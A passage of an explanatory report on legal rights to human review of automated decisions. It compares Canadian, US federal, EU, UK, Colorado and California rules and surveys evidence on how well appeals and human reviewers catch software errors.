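The main argument against stays is their cost. Suppose the benefits authority stops payments of $250 a month to 100 people, all of whom appeal, and reviews take two months. Continuing the payments during review costs $50,000. If ten of the decisions were wrong, $45,000 goes to people who were not entitled to it, and if the authority recovers 60% of that, it loses $18,000. Without a stay, ten people go two months without money they were owed and receive it later as back pay. The stay is worth its cost if waiting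 would do each of them more than $1,800 of harm.

More generally, a stay is justified when

*H* > *u* × *B* × (1 − *p*) / *p*

where *H* is the harm that waiting does to someone whose payments the authority wrongly stopped, *B* is the amount it pays each person during the review, *u* is the share of wrong payments that it never recovers, and *p* is the proportion of appealed decisions that were wrong. If 40 of the 100 decisions were wrong instead of ten, the threshold falls from $1,800 to $300. An unreliable system therefore makes stays easier to justify. Faster reviews help as well, since they reduce both the cost of a stay and the harm of going without one.

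Losing a home would easily exceed either threshold, while a short delay to a small supplement might not reach the higher one. But the formula leaves out the $500 debt that each person who loses an appeal then owes the authority. Someone unsure of her case may decline a stay for fear of that debt. The authority could reduce her fear by recovering the money slowly, or by waiving it if she appealed in good faith, although this would raise *u* and therefore the cost.

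Suspending a decision helps less when the person never had the benefit, because suspending a refusal does not create a payment. A new applicant therefore needs provisional support or a faster review. An employer that holds a vacancy open for a rejected candidate keeps someone else waiting, so offering the candidate a provisional interview is less disruptive. A delivery platform can usually restore a courier's income during a review by reopening his account, but not if he is accused of assaulting a customer. It could then keep the account suspended and pay him part of his average earnings until it decides.

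### Canada's impact levels

Triage starts when a complaint arrives, but Canada's federal government also sorts automated decision systems by impact before they make any decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it puts such a system into production, and to publish the results. The Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four impact levels.

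The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat distinguishes the levels by how reversible a decision's effects are and how long they last. Effects are brief and reversible at the lowest level, and irreversible and perpetual at the highest. The department's duties depend on the level. According to the Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, for instance, outside review of the system becomes compulsory at level 2.

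Recourse depends less on the assessment score than some other duties do. In one completed assessment, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, the department had no duties on staff training, business continuity or approval to operate the system. It still had to explain decisions and, where appropriate, tell clients how to challenge them.

The Canadian levels cannot replace triage, because they describe a system's expected effects, not what has happened to a particular person. A tool that usually causes brief delays might hold up one person's payment the day before an eviction. The levels also depend on departments assessing their own projects candidly. Publishing the assessments helps outsiders catch ones that are too generous, but only if they know enough about the system to dispute the answers.

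### The American rules for federal agencies

The White House's 2022 blueprint promised people a way to reach a human. In March 2024, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies' spending and management, instructed agencies to provide one. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) required agencies, where practicable, to provide timely human consideration through a "fallback and escalation system" when someone wanted to contest the negative effects of AI. Agencies could expand an existing appeals process to meet this requirement. If they could not offer an appeal, they had to create another form of human oversight.

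Agencies also had to notify people of adverse decisions resulting from AI, tell them how to get in touch and explain any right to appeal. In many cases they had to let people opt out of the AI and deal with a human instead, although fraud detection was among the exceptions. These duties took effect on 1 December 2024, but OMB rescinded the whole memorandum four months later.

Its replacement, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025), is still in force. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety.

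| | 2024 memorandum | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review and appeal | Required where practicable, through a fallback and escalation system | Required "when appropriate", with no mention of such a system |
| Notice of an adverse decision | Required, with contact details and any appeal rights | No general duty |
| Opting out in favour of a human | Required where practicable, with exceptions | Only in pilot projects, when possible |

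Losing notice may do more damage than losing the escalation system, because a right to appeal is of little use to someone who doesn't know there is anything to appeal. Other laws may still require notice, as they do for many benefits. M-25-21 does not require a stay during the review, and neither did the appeal provisions it replaced.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply M-25-21's minimum practices to high-impact systems or stop using those systems. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* and found that compliance was uneven. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses. The State Department's updated inventory had no information about an appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses, and the Department of Homeland Security had not published an update.

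In its updated AI inventory, published in July, Homeland Security described an appeal process as "not applicable" to a screening tool that the Transportation Security Administration had started using in June. A policy lawyer quoted in FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) objected that the tool could lead to someone being detained or prevented from travelling. The department also stopped classifying a border identity tool as high-impact, without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguards it had previously listed.

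Classification is now the weakest point in the American design, because the memorandum's appeal requirement does not cover systems that an agency considers less than high-impact. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants usually does not qualify as high-impact. It reasoned that the AI's output is generally not a principal basis for the decision when an official independently reviews the data and the logic before adopting it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, replied in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) that summaries and recommendations about a candidate are still likely to strongly influence who gets the job.

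The argument depends on how independent the official's review is, which a rejected candidate cannot easily find out. Canada avoids part of this problem because its directive covers systems that support decisions as well as those that make them, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Even when an American agency classifies its system as high-impact, M-25-21 governs only the agency's conduct, and OMB says it "does not create rights or obligations for the public". A traveller whom the screening tool wrongly flags would need a right to appeal under another law.

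## The legal right to human review

M-25-21 gives a wrongly flagged traveller no enforceable rights, but European, British and some American state laws let people demand that a human reconsider a decision. In Europe and Britain, the right generally depends on whether a human had a meaningful part in the original decision. In Colorado, from 1 January 2027, it will depend on whether the software influenced the result. If software influenced a decision in which a human also had a meaningful part, a rejected applicant may therefore have a right to review in Colorado but not in Ireland.

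### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right "not to be subject to" certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union has ruled that this right is a prohibition, which applies even if nobody invokes it. An organisation therefore has to check whether Article 22 allows a decision to be automated before automating it.

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only if there is a decision about a person and that decision is *solely* automated. The term "decision" is broad, and can cover a calculated score as well as a formal refusal. In guidelines issued in 2018, European data protection regulators said that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. For the involvement to count, the human must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. A decision is therefore still solely automated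 if an employee routinely approves whatever the software produces.

The decision must also have a legal effect or a similarly significant one, so a badly chosen film recommendation does not qualify. Ending someone's benefits has a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble gives refusing an online credit application and recruiting without human intervention as examples of decisions with a similarly significant effect.

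If a decision meets all these conditions, the organisation may automate it only when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

When an organisation relies on a contract or consent to make an automated decision, the GDPR gives people the right to human intervention, to give their point of view and to contest the decision. If the organisation relies on a law instead, that law has to provide suitable safeguards. The invented benefits authority would probably rely on a law, so an applicant's right to a reviewer might come from that law rather than the GDPR. If none of these three exceptions applies, the automated decision is unlawful, even if the organisation offers a review afterwards.

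Article 22 sets no deadline for human review, but under the GDPR's general rule on requests, organisations have one month to tell a person what they have done about a request, or up to three months in complicated cases. Article 22 also gives little detail on how to carry out the review. The 2018 guidelines call for someone able to change the decision to assess the case thoroughly, including anything new the person submits.

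### When the score is the decision

Lenders often buy credit scores from specialist agencies. The agency can say that it only supplied information, and the lender can say that an employee made the decision. The Court of Justice addressed this arrangement in *SCHUFA* (2023), a case about Germany's largest credit agency.

A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving SCHUFA's assessment of her. When she asked SCHUFA about the data it held, it gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that its customers made the decisions. A German court asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

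The Court held that it could, provided the third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court, an insufficient score led to a refusal in almost every case. The Court of Justice was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted, the applicant could not get an explanation from the agency, and the lender generally could not give one because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

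The judgment makes it harder for lenders to avoid Article 22 by placing a loan officer at the end of the process, because the agency may already have made the prohibited decision. It also leaves the agency with few exceptions. The agency usually has no contract with the people it scores, so it needs their explicit consent or a law that authorises the scoring. The German court seriously doubted that the relevant German provision was compatible with EU law, and the Court of Justice left that question to it.

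The agency's reviewer can correct the applicant's score but cannot grant the loan, so she still has to persuade the lender to decide again. The phrase "draws strongly" is also open to dispute. A lender that refuses 95 of 100 people with low scores clearly fits, but one that refuses 60 of them, after looking at their income and savings, might not.

### Proposals to relax Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that is separate from the AI Omnibus. The new wording would list when organisations may make solely automated decisions, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. The same three exceptions would remain, but a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision.

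That could be a substantial change. Regulators have interpreted "necessary" strictly, so a lender whose staff could reasonably have assessed an application has struggled to show that it needed to automate the decision. Under the Commission's wording, the lender would no longer have to show that. Its customers would keep the right to human intervention, which would matter more because companies could automate more decisions.

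On 21 October 2026, member state governments agreed their negotiating position on simplifying the data protection, privacy and cyber reporting rules, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The current Article 22 applies until they and the European Parliament agree on a text and adopt it.

The United Kingdom has already gone further. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the British version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force in February 2026:

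- Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful has to consider, among other things, how far the decision was based on profiling.
- Article 22B keeps a general ban, with exceptions, on significant automated decisions that use sensitive data.
- Article 22C requires organisations to tell people about significant automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.
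- Article 22D lets a minister make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement or a significant effect, and on the safeguards.

A British company that doesn't use sensitive data can therefore automate a significant decision without meeting one of the three old exceptions, as long as it has another lawful basis for using the data and provides the safeguards. A refused applicant still has a right to human review, but she can no longer argue that the company should not have automated the decision. She may also find it harder to bring a claim against a credit agency, because *SCHUFA* was decided after Brexit and British courts do not have to follow it.

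### Colorado's different trigger

Colorado passed the first broad American state law on high-risk AI in 2024 but never put it into effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaced it with a narrower law that applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. The final Senate vote was 34 to 1, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), and the governor signed the bill on 14 May.

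The law applies when software "materially influences" a decision. This means the output must be more than a minimal factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking people, scoring them or narrowing the options. Incidental and clerical uses do not count. The law can still apply when a human makes the final decision, even if they make it carefully.

The law has large exclusions, however. It does not cover fraud prevention, content moderation or tools that only summarise information for a human. Insurers that comply with Colorado's existing rules on algorithms are largely exempt, as are many health-care organisations except when they act as employers. The employment provisions cover work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, so they might exclude a delivery courier who works as an independent contractor. Although the law covers public benefits,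 it defines a deployer as a person "doing business in Colorado", so a state agency might argue that it is not a deployer.

A deployer must give notice before using the software, but a prominent public notice or link is enough. If the result is adverse, the deployer has 30 days to send the person a plain description of the decision and the software's part in it. The deployer must also explain how to get more information, correct personal data and request a review.

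The reviewer must have authority to approve, change or override the decision. The law also requires the reviewer to:

- consider relevant, available primary evidence;
- have training in how to conduct the review;
- not default to the software's output;
- have enough information to understand the output's purpose and limitations, the categories of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

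The last requirement depends on the provider, which may have built its product on another company's model. Colorado's August 2026 draft rules addressed this by extending duties to "midstream" developers, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). A company that builds another firm's system into its own product would have had to obtain that firm's documentation and pass it on.

### How much review is commercially reasonable

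A Colorado deployer has to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The statute does not define this phrase, so a company could try to use it to refuse all reviews. To prevent this, the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) put the burden of proof on the deployer, which would need specific evidence about matters such as the cost of the review, the harm to the person and whether that harm was reversible. The draft presumed that a review was reasonable if the person had suffered a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need.

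In one of the draft's examples, a property company refuses to renew a tenant's lease because software predicts that she won't pay her rent. The software counted violations of her rental agreement but had no record that investigators had cleared her of some of them. Running it again would not help because it would still lack that information, so a reviewer has to consider her evidence directly. In a second version, she has a clean record and the software still predicts that she won't pay. The reviewer then has to examine the system, and if the company cannot repair it, a human must make a new decision.

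In a third example, a shop's software refuses a woman a store credit card, and the reviewer confirms that it worked properly and that her credit score was too low. The draft says the reviewer can stop there without examining the underlying evidence. That is hard to reconcile with the statute, which requires a reviewer to consider relevant primary evidence. The draft also treats the fact that the software worked properly as proof that the decision was correct. She could separately ask to correct her data, but only if she suspected an error.

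The same draft required an independent reviewer who had not made the original decision and did not work under the person who had, "whenever feasible". Senior managers could not steer the reviewer, and decision-making software could not assist. The deployer had to acknowledge a request within 10 days and finish the review within 45. Where possible, it also had to suspend the adverse outcome in the meantime. The reviewer's reasons had to address the person's evidence instead of repeating how the software generally works.

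### The dispute over the draft rules

Colorado's attorney general had to adopt rules before 1 January 2027, according to his office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The office released a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October, where both business groups and consumer advocates objected to the draft.

The main dispute was about how to prove that software influenced a decision. Under the October draft, the attorney general would presume material influence if the software's output concerned the person, the decision-maker had reviewed it, and it was consistent with the outcome. A deployer could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the decision-maker had independently reviewed substantial information, or that it consistently applied a fixed cut-off.

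Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, argued that this confused correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion as the software would trigger the presumption, so the rule would penalise accurate software and give companies less reason to have humans review its output. The Chamber wanted the attorney general to replace the consistency test with one based on the reviewer's authority, knowledge and independence.

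The statistical point is sound. Suppose software recommends rejecting 80 of 100 job applicants, and a recruiter who sees the recommendations but ignores them also rejects 80. Even if the two sets of rejections are unrelated, about 64 applicants will be in both. The presumption would therefore apply to about 64 of the recruiter's 80 rejections, although the software influenced none of them.

But the employer can know whether the recruiter ignored the software and the rejected applicants cannot, so a presumption that the employer can rebut puts the burden of proof on the side with the evidence. An employer could easily produce good evidence by having recruiters write down their own assessment before they open the score. In the comment that Contestability summarises, Kerry Thornhill similarly asked for records, made at the time, of what a human decision-maker actually considered.

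The Chamber also objected to the rules on human review, which it called more prescriptive than the statute. It said the statute requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision, but the statute also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence, understand the output and not default to it. The Chamber has a better case against details that the legislature did not include, such as the 45-day limit in the August draft, although the legislature instructed the attorney general to clarify and implement the right.

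The American privacy advocacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay objected from the other side. EPIC called the proposals a positive step, but its lawyer Kara Williams testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility" for harm.

A deployer might use a fixed cut-off to do that. An employer that rejects everyone with less than a year of experience could argue that its software's score made no difference, because the cut-off would have excluded the applicant anyway. The argument works if she has less than a year of experience. But if the software misread the dates on her CV, she was excluded because of that mistake and especially needs the review. The Chamber's proposal to exclude from the law all tools that apply preset criteria would make this problem worse.

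The Chamber also asked for at least 12 months between publication of the final rules and their effective date. The attorney general's office offered only to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapted. The Chamber said this offer would not bind later decisions. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that companies in technology, banking and other industries also pressed the attorney general about possible conflicts with existing laws.

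The attorney general adopted final rules on 19 November, giving companies six weeks to prepare, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter article for recruiters. In Staney's account, the rules presume material influence when software produces a score, rank, classification or recommendation about a person and the deployer reviews that output before or during the decision. Employers can rebut the presumption by showing that the recruiter considered other material, had enough time to do so and was free to overrule the score.

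### Enforcement in Colorado

Only the attorney general can enforce the rights to notice, correction and review. A person whose employer ignores her request cannot sue under the new law, but she keeps any claim under other laws, such as those against discrimination. If the attorney general thinks a company can cure a violation, he must first give it 60 days to do so, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. This requirement expires in 2030.

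An employer can take 30 days to notify an applicant. If she requests a review at once and the employer ignores her for the 45 days in the August draft, 75 days have passed. Even if the attorney general sends a notice that same day, he ordinarily has to wait until day 135 to sue, and by then the employer will probably have filled the job.

The attorney general will also have limited staff. For the 2026–27 budget year, the legislature gave his department an extra $46,190, assuming that the law would require two-fifths of one full-time employee. The law takes effect halfway through that year, so later budgets may be larger. One case against a big employer could also help many applicants. But with so few staff, he will probably pursue patterns of violations and leave most individual refusals alone.

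### California's opt-out or appeal

California's new regulations on automated decision-making technology also take effect on 1 January 2027. Their trigger is closer to Europe's, since they apply when software replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that the regulations do not apply if a human knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has authority to make or change the decision.

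The technology trade group CCIA (2026) urged Colorado to move closer to this standard, warning that the state's much lower threshold could disrupt routine business and leave companies with conflicting obligations in different states. It wanted a presumption that the law does not cover general-purpose AI tools if a human keeps full authority over the decision, even when that person refers to the output. This would be convenient for employers, but it would make formal authority decisive even though a recruiter with full authority may still follow the score every time.

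When the California regulations apply, the business can choose between letting people opt out of the technology before the decision and letting them appeal afterwards to a human who can overturn it. Opting out requires people to predict whether a machine or a human will treat them better, and may put them in a slower queue. An appeal is more useful to someone the software has already refused, and it means the business doesn't have to run a second process for everyone who opts out.

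In hiring and admissions, a business does not have to offer either option if it uses the technology only to assess whether someone can do the job or the course, and the technology works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. This exception removes the right from many of the people software screens most heavily. The regulations also cover only businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million, and exclude most non-profits and public bodies. Colorado's law has no size threshold and applies to non-profits.

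The exception does not cover dismissal, which takes away income a worker already has. California also has a separate law on discipline and dismissal, SB 947, which the governor signed in September 2026. A year earlier he had vetoed SB 7, which would have barred employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers.

### Does "solely automated" reward token review?

Critics of the European approach argue that if human involvement takes a decision outside the law, companies will add as little of it as they can. In an invented example, a company refuses 10,000 people a year and pays its reviewers $40 an hour. If it leaves the refusals fully automated and 5% of those people request a half-hour review, the reviews cost $10,000. If an employee instead spends 15 seconds approving each refusal, the cost is about $1,700. If those 15 seconds were enough to take the decisions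 outside the law, the company would save money by giving everyone a worthless review instead of giving a useful one to the people who request it.

The European guidelines, the British definition and the Californian test all require more than a human signature on an automated decision. Courts have enforced this requirement too. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement was little more than symbolic when Uber closed drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. *SCHUFA* treats some scores as decisions before a lender's employee sees them, so the employee's later sign-off does not avoid the rules.

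The objection has more force in practice, because the affected person does not see those 15 seconds. She receives a letter with an employee's name on it, and to challenge the decision she must first suspect that the employee did nothing. The GDPR requires an organisation to demonstrate that it complies, but usually only after someone has challenged it. A regulator could learn a good deal from records such as the time spent on each file and how often staff depart from the recommendation, but an applicant has only her own refusal to go on.

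Colorado's trigger largely removes the incentive, since adding a 15-second approval does not make the score less influential. But as the Chamber pointed out, an employer whose staff do careful work may get little legal credit for it. The right to rebut the presumption reduces that problem but does not eliminate it. A company could also save money at the later stage instead, by claiming that proper reviews are commercially unreasonable, or by spending the same 15 seconds on each one and trusting that the attorney general will not notice.

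A trigger based on influence is therefore better for the affected person, because she doesn't have to prove what happened inside the company to get a review. The European approach can still encourage good decisions where regulators check records, since a company then has a reason to have people judge cases carefully before it refuses anyone. The value of that judgment depends partly on whether people who can see a score can disagree with it, which experimenters have tested.

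### One applicant under four laws

| Law | Trigger | Reviewer's powers | Deadline | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect | "Human intervention"; guidelines require authority to change the decision | One month to respond to a request, or three in complicated cases | Data protection authorities; people can also sue |
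| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Human intervention by the organisation | The same general limits on requests | The data protection regulator; people can also sue |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | An adverse decision that software materially influenced | Approve, change or override | 30 days for the disclosure; 45 days for a review in the August draft | The attorney general alone |
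| California regulations | Software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Overturn the decision, if the business offers an appeal | 15 business days to act on an opt-out | The state privacy agency and the attorney general |

Thornhill's rejected job applicant had four months of experience on file, and the employer wanted twelve. Suppose she actually has fourteen, but the software misread a date on her CV. It scored her 55, and a recruiter who interviews nobody below 60 spent 15 seconds confirming her rejection.

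In the European Union, the rejected applicant has a strong case that the decision was solely automated, so the employer would need one of the exceptions. It might argue that automation was necessary to enter into a contract with anyone because it received too many applications to read them all. If that argument succeeds, she can demand human intervention. If it fails, the rejection was unlawful. In the United Kingdom, the employer probably doesn't need an exception, but it has to tell her about the decision and let her contest it before a human.

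In California, a 15-second review would probably fail the test for human involvement, so the regulations would apply if the employer is large enough. But the employer could invoke the hiring exception, and then it would not have to offer the applicant an opt-out or an appeal unless she shows that the software did not work properly or discriminated unlawfully. She could still request information about how the software produced her score.

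Under Colorado's law, the score almost certainly influenced the outcome, because it decided who got an interview. The employer has to tell her so within 30 days, and she can correct the date and request a review. If 100 of the 5,000 people the employer rejected request reviews and each takes half an hour, that is 50 hours of work. A large employer would struggle to call that commercially unreasonable, even if it could not review all 5,000. If it refuses anyway, her only recourse under this law is to complain to the attorney general.

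Now suppose the recruiter spent ten minutes on her application, weighed the score against the rest of her file, and rejected her because of the same misread date. She would probably keep her rights under Colorado law, since the score still affected the outcome. Under the other three laws, she would probably have no right to human review, because a human has already made the decision. She could still have the date corrected under general data protection law, but the employer would not have to reconsider her application.

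## How many wrong decisions appeals correct

An appeal corrects a wrong decision only if the affected person files it and the reviewer reaches the right answer. Legislators have written detailed requirements for reviewers, but the number of corrections can depend far more on how many people appeal.

The hypothetical benefits authority refuses 20,000 claims a year, 2,000 of them wrongly. Suppose that 10% of the people it wrongly refused appeal, and that 2% of the 18,000 it rightly refused also appeal. Reviewers grant 80% of the valid appeals and mistakenly grant 5% of the invalid ones.

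| | Wrongly refused | Rightly refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2,000 | 18,000 | 20,000 |
| Appeals | 200 | 360 | 560 |
| Successful appeals | 160 | 18 | 178 |

The share of wrong refusals that appeals correct is the share of wrongly refused people who appeal, multiplied by the share of their appeals that reviewers grant. Here that is 10% × 80%, or 8%, which leaves 1,840 wrong refusals in place. An official could still present the overturn rate of 32% (178 of 560 appeals) as a sign that the appeals process works.

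Perfect reviewers would correct only 40 more wrong refusals. If half of the people wrongly refused appealed, the same imperfect reviewers would correct 640 more. Perfect reviewers would then correct another 200, rather than 40.

The overturn rate would also rise, to 818 out of 1,360, or 60%, although the software would be making the same mistakes as before. A fall in the rate can be just as misleading. If reviewers became careless and granted only 20% of valid appeals, 58 of the original 560 would succeed, an overturn rate of 10%. That happens to match the true share of refusals that are wrong, even though the reviewers would be rejecting most valid appeals. Overturn rates also leave out people the authority wrongly approved, who have no reason to appeal.

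### Appeals against American health insurers

Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of America's public health insurance for older people. Its insurers often require approval before treatment, called prior authorisation, and patients or their doctors can appeal a denial. *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), from the health policy organisation KFF, found that large Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67% of the standard denials that people appealed in 2025. The rate was 47% for privately managed Medicaid plans and 43% for plans on the federal insurance marketplace.

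Those insurers did not have to report how many appeals they received, so an insurer that reported overturning 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none.

The most recent figures on how often people appeal are a year older. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part. People appealed 11.5% of those denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the denials that were appealed. Appeals therefore at least partly reversed about 380,000 denials, while 3.6 million went unchallenged. The fall from 80.7% to 67% may not be a real trend, because the newer figure leaves out smaller insurers and urgent requests, and KFF weighted it by enrolment.

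Take-up and the overturn rate are not enough to work out how many denials were wrong. Suppose every reversal corrected a mistake and every upheld denial was right. The share of all denials that were wrong could then range from 9%, if everyone with a wrong denial appealed, to 98%, if every unchallenged denial was wrong. The assumption about reversals is also doubtful, since KFF points out that some denials may have been reversed because the first request lacked a document. In those cases the patient still had to wait for treatment, but the insurer may have been right to refuse the first request.

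Both rates also vary with the kind of case. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs, people appealed 19.6% of denials for ambulance transport in 2022, and 26.3% of those appeals succeeded. They appealed only 1.5% of denials for certain medical equipment, but 63.9% of those appeals succeeded. Perhaps only people with strong cases appealed over equipment, or perhaps a larger share of the equipment denials were wrong. These figures don't show which explanation is right.

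Insurers' incentives may also matter. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a denial on appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in Medicaid managed care or the federal marketplace. The inspector general of the US health department has suggested that insurers check their denials more carefully at the first appeal when they expect outside review. If so, automatic review can help even patients whose cases never reach the independent reviewer.

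Insurers use AI to assess only some requests, and the published data do not separate the denials it influenced from the rest. The figures therefore show how seldom people appeal and how often they win when they do, but they cannot establish an error rate for any insurer's software.

Estimating an error rate requires checking decisions that nobody challenged. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) does this for 188 debt cases in Los Angeles, where only 6% of defendants in debt cases respond. A default judgment is a ruling for the creditor that a court makes because the defendant has not responded. The researchers found that 4% of the judgments had defects so serious that the court should not have granted them, such as a debt too old to sue over. In another 10%, the court should have reduced the amount, and 32% contained errors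 that the creditor should have had to fix first.

Human staff, not AI, had checked these cases. The court receives up to 30,000 such requests a year, so at a 4% rate it would issue about 1,200 judgments that it should have refused outright. If it relied on defendants to object, it would miss most of them.

### Whether reviewers notice a system's mistakes

The research on reviewers is indirect evidence about appeals, because most of it examines people who make a first decision with a computer's advice. In an appeal, the applicant has already disputed the result and may have sent new evidence, which could make mistakes easier to find. However, the reviewer may also be reluctant to contradict a colleague.

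An early field study, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), had fairly encouraging results. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began giving staff on its child-protection hotline a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. The system flagged the highest-risk cases for mandatory investigation, which staff could decline only with a supervisor's approval. A technical fault then caused some scores to be calculated from wrong data. The study compared the scores that staff saw with those the model would have produced from correct data.

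Staff investigated 66% of all cases that the tool flagged as mandatory, but 57% of those it flagged only because of the fault. Among cases with displayed scores between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Scores that were too high showed no similarly clear pattern outside the highest-risk group. Staff therefore often protected children whose risk the tool had underestimated, but were less reliable at sparing families an investigation that the tool had wrongly prompted.

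De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could still consult the caller's account and the county's records, and had learned the job before the tool arrived. New staff who have always had a score might do worse. The study also counts a score as wrong when it differs from what the model should have produced, but a correctly calculated score can still be wrong about a child.

Two years later, the policy scholar Ben Green was much more pessimistic. He argued that people cannot reliably perform the oversight that policies require, so the policies legitimize flawed government algorithms without fixing them. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that their proposed form of oversight worked before relying on it.

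A large experiment supports part of that critique. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran it in 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, and Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional made twelve choices, each between two applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if the applicants they picked had performed well.

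One group chose without AI. A second saw recommendations from a "fair" model that had no access to gender or nationality. A third saw recommendations from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on this model could lead them to discriminate. The group still followed it as readily as the second group followed the fair model, and its choices shifted against women and Italians.

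Yet the professionals often overrode both models. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues see this as *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to disregard a computer's advice, rather than *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on it too much. The professionals overrode the AI partly to suit their own preferences, so their overrides did not remove the discrimination. In follow-up interviews, participants said they put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

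*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination*, published by the European Commission's EU Policy Lab in January 2025, recommends monitoring the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions, giving decision-makers data on their own performance, and providing guidelines on overriding the AI. An appeals office could give its reviewers similar data by telling them which of their rulings a higher body later reversed.

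In a University of Washington experiment, people chose which job candidates to interview after seeing simulated AI recommendations with different degrees of racial bias. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants' choices reflected that bias, although the qualified candidates had equal credentials.

The strength of automation bias seems to depend heavily on who takes part and what they have to do. Of the experiments collected in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and earned more by working quickly. The three that gave experts a realistic task found much weaker evidence of bias, and the four that found no bias also used experts on suitable tasks. *International AI Safety Report 2026*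 (2026) similarly concludes that the problem persists but varies with the task, the interface and whether people are held accountable for their decisions.

Organisations can make the bias worse by making it more work to disagree with the AI than to agree. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to correct each figure they marked as wrong accepted more of the incorrect suggestions. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. Attitudes to AI were the strongest predictor of performance, and sceptics caught more errors than enthusiasts.

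The same pressure may exist in public offices. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) reports a civil society worker's concern about Avola, a tool that recommends decisions to caseworkers who officially have the final say. The worker feared that caseworkers short of time might avoid disagreeing with Avola if they had to justify each disagreement in a report to quality assurance staff. The study did not measure how often caseworkers gave in. The benefits authority could easily avoid the problem by requiring equally full reasons for upholding a refusal and for reversing it.

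### What people want from a review

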